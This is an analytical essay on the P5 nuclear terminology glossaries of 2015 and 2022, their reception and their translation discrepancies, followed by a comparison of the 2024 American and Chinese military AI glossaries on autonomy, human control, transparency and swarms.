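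The glossary that the P5 gave the Review Conference in 2015 does not explain "strategic stability". The term usually refers to a balance in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first, though governments disagree about what belongs in it. The omission is awkward because three months earlier, at their London conference in February, the five had stressed that further disarmament would require taking into account "all factors that could affect global strategic stability". A state without nuclear weapons could not learn from the glossary what would have to change before the five disarmed further.

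Alert status, meaning how quickly a state could fire its weapons, is a standard subject of disarmament proposals. The unofficial 2008 glossary had at least paired "no first use" with its Chinese equivalent and defined deterrence. The official glossary gave less information on both terms.

The five states have not explained these omissions. They could have judged the terms too political for a first phase, or tried to define them and failed. The second explanation fits the reports of substantive disputes, and a consensus definition of no first use would have been difficult because only China had adopted the policy unconditionally. But the record does not show which government objected to which term.

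The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016) reports a similar criticism from an expert named Li, probably the physicist Li Bin, since the criticism closely resembles his account of 威慑. Li credited "the Glossary" with precise technical definitions but said it lacked general terms, such as deterrence, compellence and arms race, that he thought critical to understanding how Chinese and American thinking differ. He most likely meant the P5 glossary, because the 2008 book has entries for deterrence and compellence.

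Some of the gaps are in ordinary technical terms. The drafters define a launcher for an intercontinental ballistic missile but not the missile itself, and they use "warhead" in several definitions without defining it. The chapter on nuclear safety and security defines neither "safety" nor "security", although the distinction between them is hard to translate into Chinese and Russian. Most of the chapter's entries are about radiation, contamination and disaster response.

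### Reception at the 2015 Review Conference

The five presented the glossary to the conference as "an important step" in carrying out Action 5. In the committee on disarmament, a group of 159 states without nuclear weapons, led by Austria, instead pressed the humanitarian case against the weapons, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Delegates there also debated whether to start work on a treaty to close the "legal gap", the lack of an agreed legal measure to prohibit nuclear weapons. The conference failed to adopt a final document, so the members did not jointly assess the glossary.

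Before the conference, BASIC's *Can the P5 process deliver on disarmament?* had called a common glossary one of the principal achievements of the five governments' meetings, although the British-American research group was otherwise critical of their secrecy. In a January 2015 briefing for BASIC, Chandley argued that many disarmament terms have several possible meanings and that standard definitions could reduce confusion and conflict over them. She also recorded the complaint that the exercise was less innovative than the five claimed because many of the chosen terms were already in other glossaries.

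Hoell and Persbo give the best account of the reaction to the glossary. It relies partly on interviews they conducted about four years later, so it is better evidence of the general complaint than of what delegates said at the time. Some non-nuclear states were disappointed that the five had simply "borrowed" definitions from the IAEA, the test-ban treaty and earlier bilateral glossaries, and had left out disarmament vocabulary. Critics took this as a sign that the five were unwilling to make progress. One said the glossary added "insult to injury" at a time when the five were questioning whether their earlier disarmament commitments still applied. An earlier report had warned that other states might see the glossary as a distraction from "real" disarmament.

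A P5 official answered both complaints, saying that the glossary was the "nuts and bolts technical work to make disarmament work" and that, by adopting existing definitions, the five states had reaffirmed the work behind them.

All five governments already belonged to the IAEA, so repeating its definitions in the glossary added little. But if the missile entries came from US–Soviet treaties, China, France and the United Kingdom were accepting terms from agreements they had never joined. Any future talks among the five on limiting missiles could start from those terms. The wording would not bind the governments, but they would have seen it and raised no objection.

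Berger and Chalmers had proposed two tests in advance: whether the five states would agree on terms that other multilateral glossaries had not already settled, and whether they would define terms useful for future disarmament, such as "nuclear warhead" or "strategic missile". The missile entries partly pass the first test. The glossary does poorly on the second because it includes neither example term, although entries such as "submarine-launched ballistic missile" and "nuclear arms reduction" could be useful in a negotiation.

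The claim that the glossary was technical work for disarmament is harder to accept. American and Soviet negotiators needed exact definitions because they were writing treaties that limited the things they defined. The five had no such negotiation under way in 2015, and Berger and Chalmers had found that the group's joint agenda looked "blank" beyond the glossary and a test-ban exercise in Jordan. The critics could not fairly blame the glossary for that, as nobody has shown that the five would have cut their arsenals without it. But they had good reason to object when the five presented it as a step towards transparency. The five governments define transparency as disclosing information about one's security policies, and the glossary contains no such information about any of them.

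## The second P5 edition and what the nuclear glossary achieved

In 2015 the five governments promised to revise their glossary in due course, but they soon stopped holding formal conferences. France did not host the one they had announced in 2016, and Russia, which was due to host next, did not hold one in 2018. Hoell and Persbo attribute this to worsening relations among the five. China took over as coordinator in July 2018 and hosted a conference in Beijing on 30 January 2019, where the five agreed on their first formal work plan. One of its five items was a second phase of the glossary, again led by China. The others were nuclear doctrines, a ban on producing fissile material for weapons, the nuclear-weapon-free zone in Southeast Asia, and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

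The glossary group met in Beijing in February, August and December 2019, and in London in February 2020 during that year's P5 conference. China wanted a long document that would show how much the five had done since 2015. Officials from other P5 states thought this was unrealistic, because in 2015 they had expected the work to take several years and now they had only months. They seem to have prevailed, since the finished edition has 60 entries, about a quarter as many as the first.

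In London the five announced that they had finalised the text, subject to approval in their capitals. They planned to present it at the Review Conference that April, but the pandemic delayed the conference. The foreword dates the glossary's completion to 2021. China submitted the P5 Working Group's glossary on behalf of all five on 31 December 2021, days before the new conference date. Neither document explains why a text finalised in February 2020 took almost two more years to appear.

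### What the 2022 edition contains

The second edition contains 60 entries (词条) in total, as the Chinese foreword states and a count confirms. But in the English foreword, the P5 Working Group wrote that the glossary is "based on" the 2015 one and contains "60 new terms", so a reader might expect the old 227 terms plus 60 more. The French and Russian forewords also call the terms new.

The second edition is closer to a supplement than a revision. None of the nine entries in its first chapter repeats a term from the same chapter of the 2015 edition. The 2022 edition has no entry for "nuclear weapon" or "primary seismic station", so readers still need the 2015 edition for the five governments' definitions of these terms, and the French and Russian mistakes in those definitions remain uncorrected.

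The new edition has the same six chapters as the first, plus a seventh on verification and a short appendix. For 27 of the 60 entries, the drafters named an outside source for the definition:

| Part | Entries | Definitions from a named source |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control and disarmament | 9 | 0 |
| Nuclear testing and monitoring | 4 | 0 |
| Production of nuclear material | 7 | 4 |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | 6 | 6 |
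| Nuclear energy | 10 | 7 |
| Nuclear safety and security | 10 | 10 |
| Verification, monitoring and inspection | 12 | 0 |
| Appendix | 2 | 0 |

Of the 27 borrowed definitions, 25 come from documents published by the IAEA and two from the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. The critics of 2015 who complained about borrowing could repeat the charge against nearly half the book. They could not easily make it against the verification chapter, where the drafters cited nobody. (They may still have adapted wording from older treaties without saying so.)

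The verification chapter is the most useful part of either edition. The P5 Working Group had used the same title in 2015 for a section of the non-proliferation chapter, but some of the terms now apply to the five states themselves. Four of the twelve new entries refer explicitly to arms control, so they describe inspections that the five might one day have to accept at their own weapons sites.

Suppose two nuclear powers agree to dismantle some warheads and to let each other check. The inspectors have to establish that the object in front of them is a real warhead, but its owner won't let them learn how it works. Most of the chapter's terms describe parts of the solution:

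- In "confirmation of item", the inspectors determine whether the object matches the features its owner declared.
- An "information barrier" is equipment or a procedure that allows the necessary measurements but keeps secret data from the inspectors.
- A "tag" gives the object a unique identity, and a "seal" shows whether anyone has opened its container.
- The "chain of custody" is the whole series of procedures that keeps the object intact and authentic until the process ends.

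The drafters also distinguished two checks that the same measuring equipment has to pass. In "equipment authentication", the monitoring side checks that the equipment gives accurate readings and that nobody has tampered with it. In "equipment certification", the inspected side checks that the equipment is safe, has no hidden capabilities and will not reveal secrets.

The five also define nuclear warhead dismantlement as taking a warhead apart, including physically separating its high explosives from its nuclear material. This is much stricter than their 2015 definition of nuclear disarmament, which covered any measure that contributes to a world without nuclear weapons. Under the new definition, a government could not claim to have dismantled a warhead by moving it into storage. The five had now defined some of the disarmament terms that critics had found missing from the first edition, and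 had returned to Des Browne's original subject, the verification of disarmament.

The political vocabulary grew much less. The section on strategic policy has three entries, and deterrence, strategic stability, no first use and alert status are again absent. "De-target" means not aiming missiles at any state's territory in peacetime. The definition does not cover how quickly a state could re-aim them, which is probably what a neighbour that felt threatened would most want to know. "Nuclear declaratory policy" is what a state announces publicly about its nuclear forces. The entry gives no example, but China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first is an obvious one.

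Some technical gaps also remain. The second edition defines the dismantlement of a nuclear warhead but not the warhead itself. It adds a definition of nuclear safety but still has none for nuclear security, which has its own section.

The five states slightly loosened their definition of transparency. In 2015 they had defined it as voluntary disclosure. In the 2022 edition, a "transparency measure" can be voluntary or agreed, and it can provide information on "plans, activities or capabilities". A treaty obligation to exchange warhead numbers would now count as transparency, whereas under the 2015 wording a government could have objected that required disclosure was not voluntary.

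### The disclaimer

The five states denied the glossary any legal status and wrote in the foreword that its definitions do not commit any country "in any legally or politically binding way" to a position in present or future negotiations. The English text of the 2015 edition had an identical disclaimer.

The disclaimer is unusually broad because it rules out political commitments as well as legal ones. Governments often make political commitments, which no court could enforce but which other governments still expect them to keep. Ruling these out made agreement easier, because an official who disliked a definition could let it pass, knowing that it would never count against his government in a negotiation. For the same reason, the inclusion of a definition is only weak evidence that all five governments would accept it in a treaty.

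Other parts of the foreword did change. In 2015, the Chinese version of the disclaimer referred to the meaning of terms in "other" international agreements (其他国际协定), which could suggest that the glossary was itself an agreement. The 2022 version uses "any" (任何), which matches the English. The five also described China's role more modestly. In the first edition they credited China's "leadership", but in the second they described China as "coordinating" the joint work, even in the account of the years before 2015. They made this change in all four languages, so it was probably deliberate, though nobody has explained it.

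The last line of the 2022 foreword matters most for the project's future. In it, the five states wrote that they intended to continue discussing "the topics and issues" in the glossary, which they could do without publishing another definition. In 2015 they had written that they intended to revise and update the glossary.

### Where the 2022 languages differ

The five had far more time to check their translations than in 2015, but the four texts still differ in ways that could matter.

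The 2022 edition introduced a new problem in the Russian text by using *боеголовка* (*boyegolovka*) for both a warhead and a reentry vehicle, the part of a missile that carries the weapon down through the atmosphere. The 2015 edition used *боезаряд* (*boyezaryad*) for a warhead and *боеголовка* only for a reentry vehicle. In the 2022 entry for "reentry vehicle", *боеголовка* means a missile part built to deliver a weapon or to test such a delivery, so it may contain no weapon. In the entry just before, on dismantlement, it means an object containing explosives and nuclear material. The English, French and Chinese texts have a separate term for each.

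There would be little risk of the two sides misreading a treaty on dismantling *боеголовки* if it also adopted the glossary's definition of dismantlement, since an empty reentry vehicle has no explosives to separate from nuclear material. The risk would be greater if the treaty only limited the number of *боеголовки*. If a missile carried three reentry vehicles and only one held a warhead, one side could count three and the other one.

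The verification chapter has a similar problem with the names of the parties. The English text distinguishes a "monitoring party" that relies on equipment, an "inspecting party" that gets access to another state's facilities, and a "verifying party" whose staff watch a facility's gates and perimeter. The Chinese and French texts make the same distinctions. The Russian text uses *проверяющая сторона*, roughly "checking party", for all three, but its entries on seals and on confirming items use a different term for the inspecting party.

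In a treaty between two states with identical rights, this would do little harm. But suppose all five received data from sensors at a Russian plant, and only one of them could send inspectors. If the Russian treaty text followed the glossary, the others could argue that they too were entitled to send inspectors.

The entry for "tag" would probably cause the most trouble, because its versions differ on which objects need one. In English, a tag identifies an item "accountable" under an agreement, which can include anything a state has to declare. In Russian and Chinese, the item has to be subject to the agreement's limits. In French, it is an item as the agreement defines it. If a treaty capped deployed missiles and also required each side to declare its stored missiles, the stored missiles would need tags under the English wording, because they are accountable, but not under the Russian or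 Chinese wording, because no limit applies to them. An American inspector who found untagged missiles in a Russian depot could then report a violation, and the Russian officers could honestly deny it.

Another difference reflects French caution. Several English entries refer to an international "agreement or arrangement" without explaining how the two differ. In five of these, the French text specifies that an arrangement is not legally binding. This looks intentional, and it settles whether an arrangement could oblige a state to admit inspectors, which the English leaves open. However, the French entry for "verification measure" mentions arrangements without this qualification, so a lawyer would have to ask whether the omission was deliberate.

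The French entry for "seal" omits a sentence that is in the other three versions. That sentence explains that an effective seal carries an identifier, so that nobody can break it and hide the fact by fitting a new one. Without that sentence, a numbered seal and a plain strip of tamper-evident tape would both meet the definition, though only the numbered seal would stop a cheat from secretly replacing it with a spare. The omission is serious for verification but easy to fix, since any technical expert who read the French would notice it.

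Two of the strategic policy entries also differ between languages. In English, nuclear declaratory policy is any announced policy "related to nuclear forces", while the Russian text limits it to policy on their use. A public promise to keep fewer than 300 warheads would fit the English definition but probably not the Russian one. In English, "positive security assurances" are promises to help a non-nuclear member of the NPT that suffers nuclear aggression or the threat of it. The French and Russian terms use the word for "guarantees", which sounds like a firmer commitment to an English speaker. The definitions describe the same help, so a treaty that included them would be safer than one that used only the term.

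Even the borrowed definitions contain errors. One IAEA entry explains when the agency can conclude that a state has no undeclared nuclear material. Among other conditions, the agency must have found no indications that would "in its judgement" be a cause for concern. The French text omits "in its judgement", which leaves unclear who decides. In the same entry, the English text refers to a conclusion about the "absence" of undeclared production, but the Russian text has "presence". In the preceding entry, a Chinese translator apparently read "where applicable" as a phrase about location and wrote 在何处应用 ("where it is applied"). The English text also contains an error, defining a safety limit as "the value of a value of quantity". These errors matter less than errors in the verification chapter would, because readers can check the borrowed definitions against the IAEA's own publications, while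 the verification chapter has no source to check against.

### What the two editions achieved

The record shows no case of negotiators using the glossary, which would be the best evidence that it helped. The officials whom Hoell and Persbo quote on the subject defended the glossary's purpose but did not describe an argument that one of its definitions had settled. The five states praised it only in general terms. Their September 2016 statement, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament* (2026), listed its publication among the things that gave them "a sound foundation for further cooperative work". They then held no formal conference for more than two years.

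Participants made a stronger case for the process than for the text. One P5 official told Hoell and Persbo that, with relations so poor, it was "a tremendous achievement" that the five were still talking at all. The glossary helped keep them talking. Its working group met four times in the year after the Beijing conference, while the group on fissile material met twice and the British-led group on nuclear doctrines met once, in New York. The doctrines group postponed a second meeting planned for November 2019 because one country's experts were unavailable, and it had still not met again by July 2020. Agreeing on a definition of "tritium" is easier than explaining when one might use nuclear weapons, and regular work on the easier task at least helps officials get to know each other.

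However, the participants seem to have valued the harder talks on doctrine more than the glossary. Officials from all five states said the doctrine talks were of "immense value". At the London conference in 2020, the five states made those talks a permanent part of their agenda but made no such promise about the glossary. A diplomat from a group of twelve non-nuclear states that includes Australia, Germany and Japan called the work on doctrines "irreplaceably important". Hoell and Persbo report no similar praise for the definitions.

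The reason is fairly clear from the subjects they expected the doctrine talks to cover, which were all disagreements about intentions. The United States believed that Russia might threaten or use a nuclear weapon early in a war to make its opponents back down, a posture known as "escalate to de-escalate". Russia thought that new American low-yield weapons made nuclear use more likely. American officials accepted that China's declared policy of no first use had not changed, but the growth of its forces made them doubt what it would do in future. Chinese officials called the policy "crystal clear". The glossary's entry for nuclear declaratory policy would classify China's promise correctly, but it would not remove American doubts about it.

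Some of the criticism concerns the P5 process as a whole. An official from the New Agenda Coalition, six non-nuclear states that press for disarmament, said that the five "simply haven't done enough" and that the results of their meetings were unclear. Browne, who had proposed the meetings, listed the common definitions among their accomplishments but also called the group "a cartel" and said he was disappointed by the lack of progress on disarmament. P5 officials responded to the charge of secrecy by saying they had briefed other states that asked.

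Outside observers and officials from non-nuclear states told Hoell and Persbo that they would understand the slow progress better if the five were clear about where they disagreed. The glossary could have helped by listing the terms on which the five failed to agree. This would have embarrassed them somewhat, but other governments would have learned more about the obstacles to disarmament from such a list than from another technical definition, such as that of a boiling water reactor.

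These interviews took place before the second edition came out, so the critics could not take its verification chapter into account. That chapter weakens their complaint that the five avoided disarmament vocabulary, but not their complaint that nothing followed from the vocabulary, because the five have not begun a joint negotiation on warheads in which they could use it. On balance, the glossary gave five suspicious governments a reason to keep meeting and produced good technical definitions, though several need repair before they go into a treaty. It did little to reduce the misunderstandings about strategy that had made a glossary seem necessary.

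### The glossary in 2026

The five states presented both editions to NPT Review Conferences as steps towards greater transparency. According to the NPT Briefing Book's *Editorial Preface* (2026), neither the 2015 nor the 2022 conference produced a substantive outcome document, so the treaty's members did not jointly assess either edition.

The next conference was no better placed to do so. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026) lists it as taking place in New York from 27 April to 22 May. Part-way through, Ray Acheson wrote in Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026) that the meeting had so far echoed the tensions and conflicts outside it. The conference then failed over Iran.

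By that time the five states were describing their joint work without mentioning the glossary. The NPT Briefing Book reprints press releases on three of their meetings in 2024. The Russian ones give little beyond the date and place. The Chinese one, on a meeting in Dubai that December, reports a candid discussion of nuclear doctrines, meant to improve understanding and prevent miscalculation. Britain took over as chair in September 2025 and had held two meetings by the end of the year. Its report to the 2026 conference described exchanges on doctrines, how each state perceives strategic risk, and practical steps to reduce it.

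It is unclear whether any of the five proposed a third phase of the glossary. These accounts mention neither a third phase nor an end to the work. In the 2022 foreword, the governments committed only to keep discussing the glossary's topics, which their talks on doctrine arguably do. The glossary work seems to have lapsed without a decision to end it.

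## The parallel AI glossaries of 2024

While the P5 glossary was lapsing, American and Chinese experts began comparing their definitions of military AI terms in a Track II dialogue between the Brookings Institution and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University. On 30 August 2024, each team published its own glossary under 26 matching headings. Some differences come from policy, such as when a human has to approve a strike, while others look like accidents of drafting.

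### How the dialogue came to want a glossary

The two institutions first met in Beijing in October 2019 and again in Munich the following February. According to Tsinghua CISS's *The Second Session of “China-US AI Security Dialogue” Held in Munich* (2020), Fu Ying and John Allen led the teams. Fu, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, chaired CISS, and Allen, a retired Marine general, was president of Brookings. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) described the first three rounds, which the teams had kept confidential until then. The participants had discussed which targets and data should be off limits for AI-enabled weapons, how humans should oversee such weapons, and what the two countries could do about international norms.

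Both teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control". The word "or" let each team keep its own idea of what this required, since oversight could mean watching a screen and control could mean approving every shot. Governments faced the same ambiguity in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In the CISS report *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治*, Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su (2023) describe a lasting dispute over "human control", most visibly between developed countries around the United States and developing countries around a coalition of thirteen.

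Early on, the Chinese experts proposed making the vocabulary more precise by grading weapons on five levels of autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated, so that the two sides could say what humans had to do at each level. Neither glossary contains such a scale.

At their ninth meeting, in Munich on 18 February 2024, the teams discussed their first six terms: weapons systems, autonomous weapons systems, unmanned systems, lethality, human–machine interaction, and autonomy and automation. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a commentary published that April, says the teams compared definitions from their own governments' agencies and did not seek "the lowest common denominator of a shared definition". By then Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, was leading the American delegation, he said at an event transcribed by Brookings (2025).

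Six months later the list had grown to 26 headings in five groups:

| Group | Headings |
|---|---|
| Weapons | weapons; weapons systems; lethal and non-lethal weapons |
| Platforms | robots; intelligent weapons; autonomous weapons; cluster/swarm systems; unmanned systems; unmanned combat, aerial, ground, surface and underwater platforms |
| Technologies | artificial intelligence; machine learning; deep learning; neural networks; autonomous control; AI life cycle |
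| Action and control | chain of command; command and control; decision point; meaningful human control |
| Humans and machines | human–machine interaction; trustworthy AI; chain of decision |

The list is mostly about weapons. It has no heading for large language models or generative AI, although ChatGPT had been public for almost two years. The teams added terms for catastrophic risk and loss of control only later.

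### Who wrote each side, and from what

The American glossary credits "the U.S. experts involved" in the dialogue without naming them. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) lists 14 members of the Chinese working group. Two were professors at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military, and two were retired senior colonels who had worked at the National Defense University. Several others were civilian scholars of international relations. The Chinese definitions therefore probably reflect usage in and around the Chinese military.

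Like the 2008 nuclear glossary, both AI glossaries borrowed most of their definitions. The American team relied on Pentagon publications and on a framework for unmanned systems from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Where it had no suitable official definition, it used definitions from research institutes. The Chinese team used the army's 2011 volume of military terms, military dictionaries and an encyclopaedia, national standards on AI, and government position papers.

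The American definition of human–machine interaction comes from a 2004 NIST text and covers only the ways operators engage with unmanned systems. The Chinese definition covers any exchange of information between people and computers, including speech recognition and virtual reality. Only the Chinese definition therefore includes an officer asking a chatbot to suggest targets, a use that a glossary of military AI should unfortunately not have left out of its American definition.

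The Chinese team may also have borrowed from an American source without saying so. Its definition of an unmanned system, an electro-mechanical system "capable of exerting its power to perform designated missions", closely follows the NIST wording in the American glossary. The Chinese entry omits NIST's exclusion of missiles, rockets and artillery, so a cruise missile could count as an unmanned system under the Chinese definition but not the American one. The American glossary is not quite consistent on this point, since it also quotes a Pentagon definition of a guided missile as an "unmanned vehicle".

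### AI and the technical terms

The American team used a Pentagon definition of AI as the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising patterns or making predictions. The Chinese team used a 2018 white paper on AI standards, which defines AI as the "theories, methods, technologies and application systems" that use computers to simulate and extend human intelligence, and to acquire and use knowledge "to obtain optimal results".

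The American definition is about what a machine can do, while the Chinese one also includes a field of research. The difference would hardly matter if the two governments promised to keep AI out of the final decision to use nuclear weapons, because both definitions cover the relevant software. But if they promised not to transfer military AI to other countries, the Chinese wording, read literally, would cover a paper on the theory of neural networks, while the American wording would not.

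The Chinese edition of Tsinghua CISS's glossary, *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), has a second paragraph under AI that the English edition omits. The computer scientists Zhang Bo and Zhu Jun divide AI there into three generations. The first combined knowledge, algorithms and computing power, and the second replaced knowledge with data. They argue that safe and reliable AI will need knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power together. An American who read only the English edition would miss the suggestion that systems built on data without explicit knowledge are not safe enough.

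Other technical entries differ only at the edges, although the edges could sometimes matter:

- The American team defined a neural network as a deep learning architecture. The Chinese team cited a national standard that includes networks with a single layer, so a very simple network counts for China only.
- An unmanned surface vessel has to be capable of autonomous navigation in the Chinese entry. In the American one it can also run by remote control, so a boat that someone steers by radio from the shore qualifies only there.
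- The Chinese version of the AI life cycle ends with the system's retirement, while the American version ends with continuous training and updates. A promise to control weapons "throughout the life cycle" would cover disposal only under the Chinese wording.

Someone who planned to use these entries in an agreement could fix them in an afternoon. The disagreements about command are harder to resolve because they reflect how the two armed forces make decisions.

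### Command and human control

"Chain of command" and "decision point" are American terms, and the Chinese team said its own vocabulary has only similar ones. For "chain of command" it offered "command relationship" (指挥关系), the line of authority from the top of the command structure to the basic combat unit. This is close to the American definition, but the Chinese entry adds that commanders may change these relationships when an operation requires it.

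The two meanings of "decision point" differ more. The American definition is a point "in space and time" at which a commander or staff expects to make a key decision. Planners can mark several in advance, for example at a river the enemy might cross. The Chinese team's nearest equivalent is 定下决心, roughly "to settle one's resolve". This is the decision a commander makes after receiving orders, grasping the superior's intention and judging the situation. The English edition translates it as "decision-making", which leaves out most of this meaning.

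Suppose the two countries agreed that a human must take charge at every decision point in an operation involving AI. American officers would take this to mean each of the moments marked in the plan. Chinese officers could reasonably conclude that the commander had met the requirement by deciding on the operation at the outset.

The Chinese team described "meaningful human control" as "not an official military term" but a concept from scholars' papers. The Pentagon's official policy also uses different words, but the American team did not warn readers of this. It took its definition from a 2015 primer by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The primer lists three components of meaningful human control: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the context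 to ensure that the attack is lawful; and engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained the operators, so that control is effective.

The Chinese entry instead focuses on timing. Humans must confirm what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as target verification, lock-on and the strike itself, so that the decision does not rest entirely on sensors or software.

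Each definition allows something the other would exclude. An American operator might send a munition to search a stretch of desert that the operator knows holds only enemy radars. If the operator also understood the weapon, the launch would arguably satisfy the American definition, but not the Chinese one, because nobody confirms the strike itself. A Chinese operator might spend a few seconds confirming each target on a screen that doesn't show why the machine chose it. That would meet the Chinese definition but not the American one, because the operator would not have enough information to judge whether each attack was lawful.

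The heading in the Chinese-language edition also differs, using 有目的的 ("purposeful") instead of 有意义的, the usual Chinese for "meaningful". For example, a hurried operator who deliberately approves a strike without understanding it exercises control that is purposeful but hardly meaningful.

The official Chinese idea of human control is probably best found under a different entry, "controllability" (可控性), which the Chinese team says is "also known as 'human control'". It requires that people be able to direct, supervise, suspend or terminate an AI system, and that humans bear ultimate responsibility. The Chinese-language edition cites two Foreign Ministry position papers for this definition. An American who looked only under "meaningful human control" could easily conclude that Beijing has no official position on human control.

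Under "trustworthy AI", the American glossary uses the official American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which comes from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive does not require a human to approve every shot. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials and foreign leaders often cite such a requirement, though it has never existed. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the situation.

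Even this flexible requirement may be weaker now. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a January 2026 Pentagon memo "apparently removed" it. Just Security still described it as Pentagon policy some months later, so its status is unclear, and a Chinese reader should not take the glossary entry as a current promise.

The American and Chinese entries on command and control appear to differ on whether a machine can hold authority. The American team distinguished command, the authority to give orders, from control, the act of giving them. People or systems that exercise control on a commander's behalf do not hold the authority themselves. Under "chain of decision", the Chinese team wrote that "operational authority" is granted to an AI system within set limits and under human supervision. The Chinese word for authority here is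 权限, which people also use for the permissions on a computer account, so the Chinese team most likely meant only that humans decide what the system may do.

The rest of the Chinese "chain of decision" seems to describe a process built around AI. The AI system identifies a target and confirms that the target is lawful, and further checks follow before anyone or anything acts on the system's decision. The American team had no such chain to define, so it had to stretch its vocabulary to fit the heading, as the Chinese team had done for "decision point". It used definitions from the Pentagon's targeting manual, in which a commander's staff carry out most of these steps, and gave no definition for "task termination" or "task reset".

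### Transparency and trust

The American team took its definition of transparency from a NIST draft on managing AI risks. Under that definition, transparency reflects how much information about an AI system, from its training data to how its owners deploy it, is available to the people who deal with it. In the Chinese entry, people must be able to understand, explain and trust how the system makes decisions, but transparency "shall not be harmful to national interests" or to the interests of stakeholders.

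A ministry that kept a system's training data secret would be less transparent by the American definition, whatever its reasons. Under the Chinese wording, it could say that disclosure would have harmed the nation, and that it had therefore been as transparent as the term requires. The P5 made a similar allowance when they based transparency on "undiminished security for all".

The glossaries do not show that the American military intends to be more open. The NIST text is civilian guidance, and the Pentagon principle that the American team quotes under "traceable" provides only for "relevant personnel" to understand AI systems, which leaves out foreign governments and most Americans. The Chinese team put the national-security exception inside the definition, while the Americans left theirs to secrecy laws. This makes the Chinese entry more candid, but it would be the worse basis for an agreement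 because each side could decide for itself when the exception applied.

The Chinese team's English and Chinese editions also differ on explainability. In the English edition, an explanation should give understandable reasons for a decision without arguing that it was "necessarily optimal". In the Chinese edition, it should not give reasons for "achieving necessary superior characteristics" (实现必要的优越特性), which makes little sense. The team cites an international standard for this entry, and a translator seems to have garbled the phrase between that standard and the glossary.

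### Clusters and swarms

The American team's entry for "intelligent cluster/swarm systems" covers groups of robots. A robotic swarm system, as defined by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, consists of robots that coordinate their actions to reach a goal. An "intelligent" swarm is a network of uninhabited vehicles that coordinate autonomously while a human gives the overall mission some direction.

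The Chinese team's first entry under this heading defines an "artificial intelligence cluster" (人工智能集群) as a set of AI computing units under unified control. The units can be servers or the specialised processors that run AI models. The definition comes from China's 2022 national standard on AI terms and describes equipment in a data centre. The second entry, on swarm intelligence, comes from a textbook. It describes many simple individuals completing a complex task by cooperating without central control. This is the idea behind a drone swarm, but neither entry mentions drones, robots or weapons.

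The confusion probably began with the word 集群, which Chinese writers use for both computer clusters and drone swarms. Someone who looked it up in the national standard would find the computing sense. Probably nobody on either side thought the two were the same thing, so the confusion was accidental rather than a disagreement.

The accident could still cause trouble. Suppose a draft agreement limited each side to 1,000 units in any "intelligent cluster" near a disputed coast. An American negotiator would take this to mean drones. A Chinese official who checked the glossary would find that the limit applied to servers, and a data centre in a coastal city could easily exceed it. The two would probably discover the mistake before signing. They could more easily miss that the Chinese AI cluster has unified control, while a swarm can work without a central controller. A rule that held whoever controls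 the "cluster" responsible would work for the servers, but with a swarm there might be nobody to hold responsible.

### Three weapons under two definitions

The two glossaries differ most on autonomous weapons. The American team quoted the Pentagon's directive, which classes a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes weapons with a human supervisor who can override them.

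The Chinese team never defined an autonomous weapon as such. Under that heading it quoted China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which the government submitted to the United Nations talks. The quoted passages explain why autonomy is useful and argue against a general ban. They also propose sorting autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. The team listed five features of an unacceptable weapon under a different heading, "weapons system":

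- lethality: the weapon carries enough payload to kill
- full autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any time during the mission
- irreversibility: nobody can stop the weapon once it is active
- indiscriminate killing: the weapon carries out its lethal task regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- evolution: the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its own functions beyond what humans predicted

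Three hypothetical weapons illustrate this. The first is a warship gun that detects and shoots down incoming missiles by itself, while an officer watches and can stop it. The second is a munition that circles over an area and dives into the first radar it finds. It has no radio link, so nobody can recall it. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the 1990s, attacks radars in roughly this way. The third is a swarm of armed drones that hunts for military vehicles. The drones learn from each attack and change their behaviour in ways their designers did not foresee, and nobody can recall them either.

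| Test | Ship's gun | Radar hunter | Learning swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: selects and engages targets by itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China: lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China: full autonomy | No | Yes | Yes |
| China: irreversibility | No | Yes | Yes |
| China: indiscriminate killing | No | No | No |
| China: evolution | No | No | Yes |
| Chinese features present | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

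All three are autonomous weapons by the American definition, but none has all five Chinese features. Even the swarm has only four, because it looks for military vehicles and does not attack everything it meets. If its programmers removed that restriction, it would have all five.

A few answers in the table are debatable. The officer on the warship might watch a whole engagement without touching anything, and someone could claim that no human had intervened. The radar hunter counts as fully autonomous only if its mission begins after launch. If the mission includes the human decision to launch, almost no weapon would qualify. The radar hunter would also attack a radar beside a hospital as readily as one in a desert, so a critic could call it indiscriminate.

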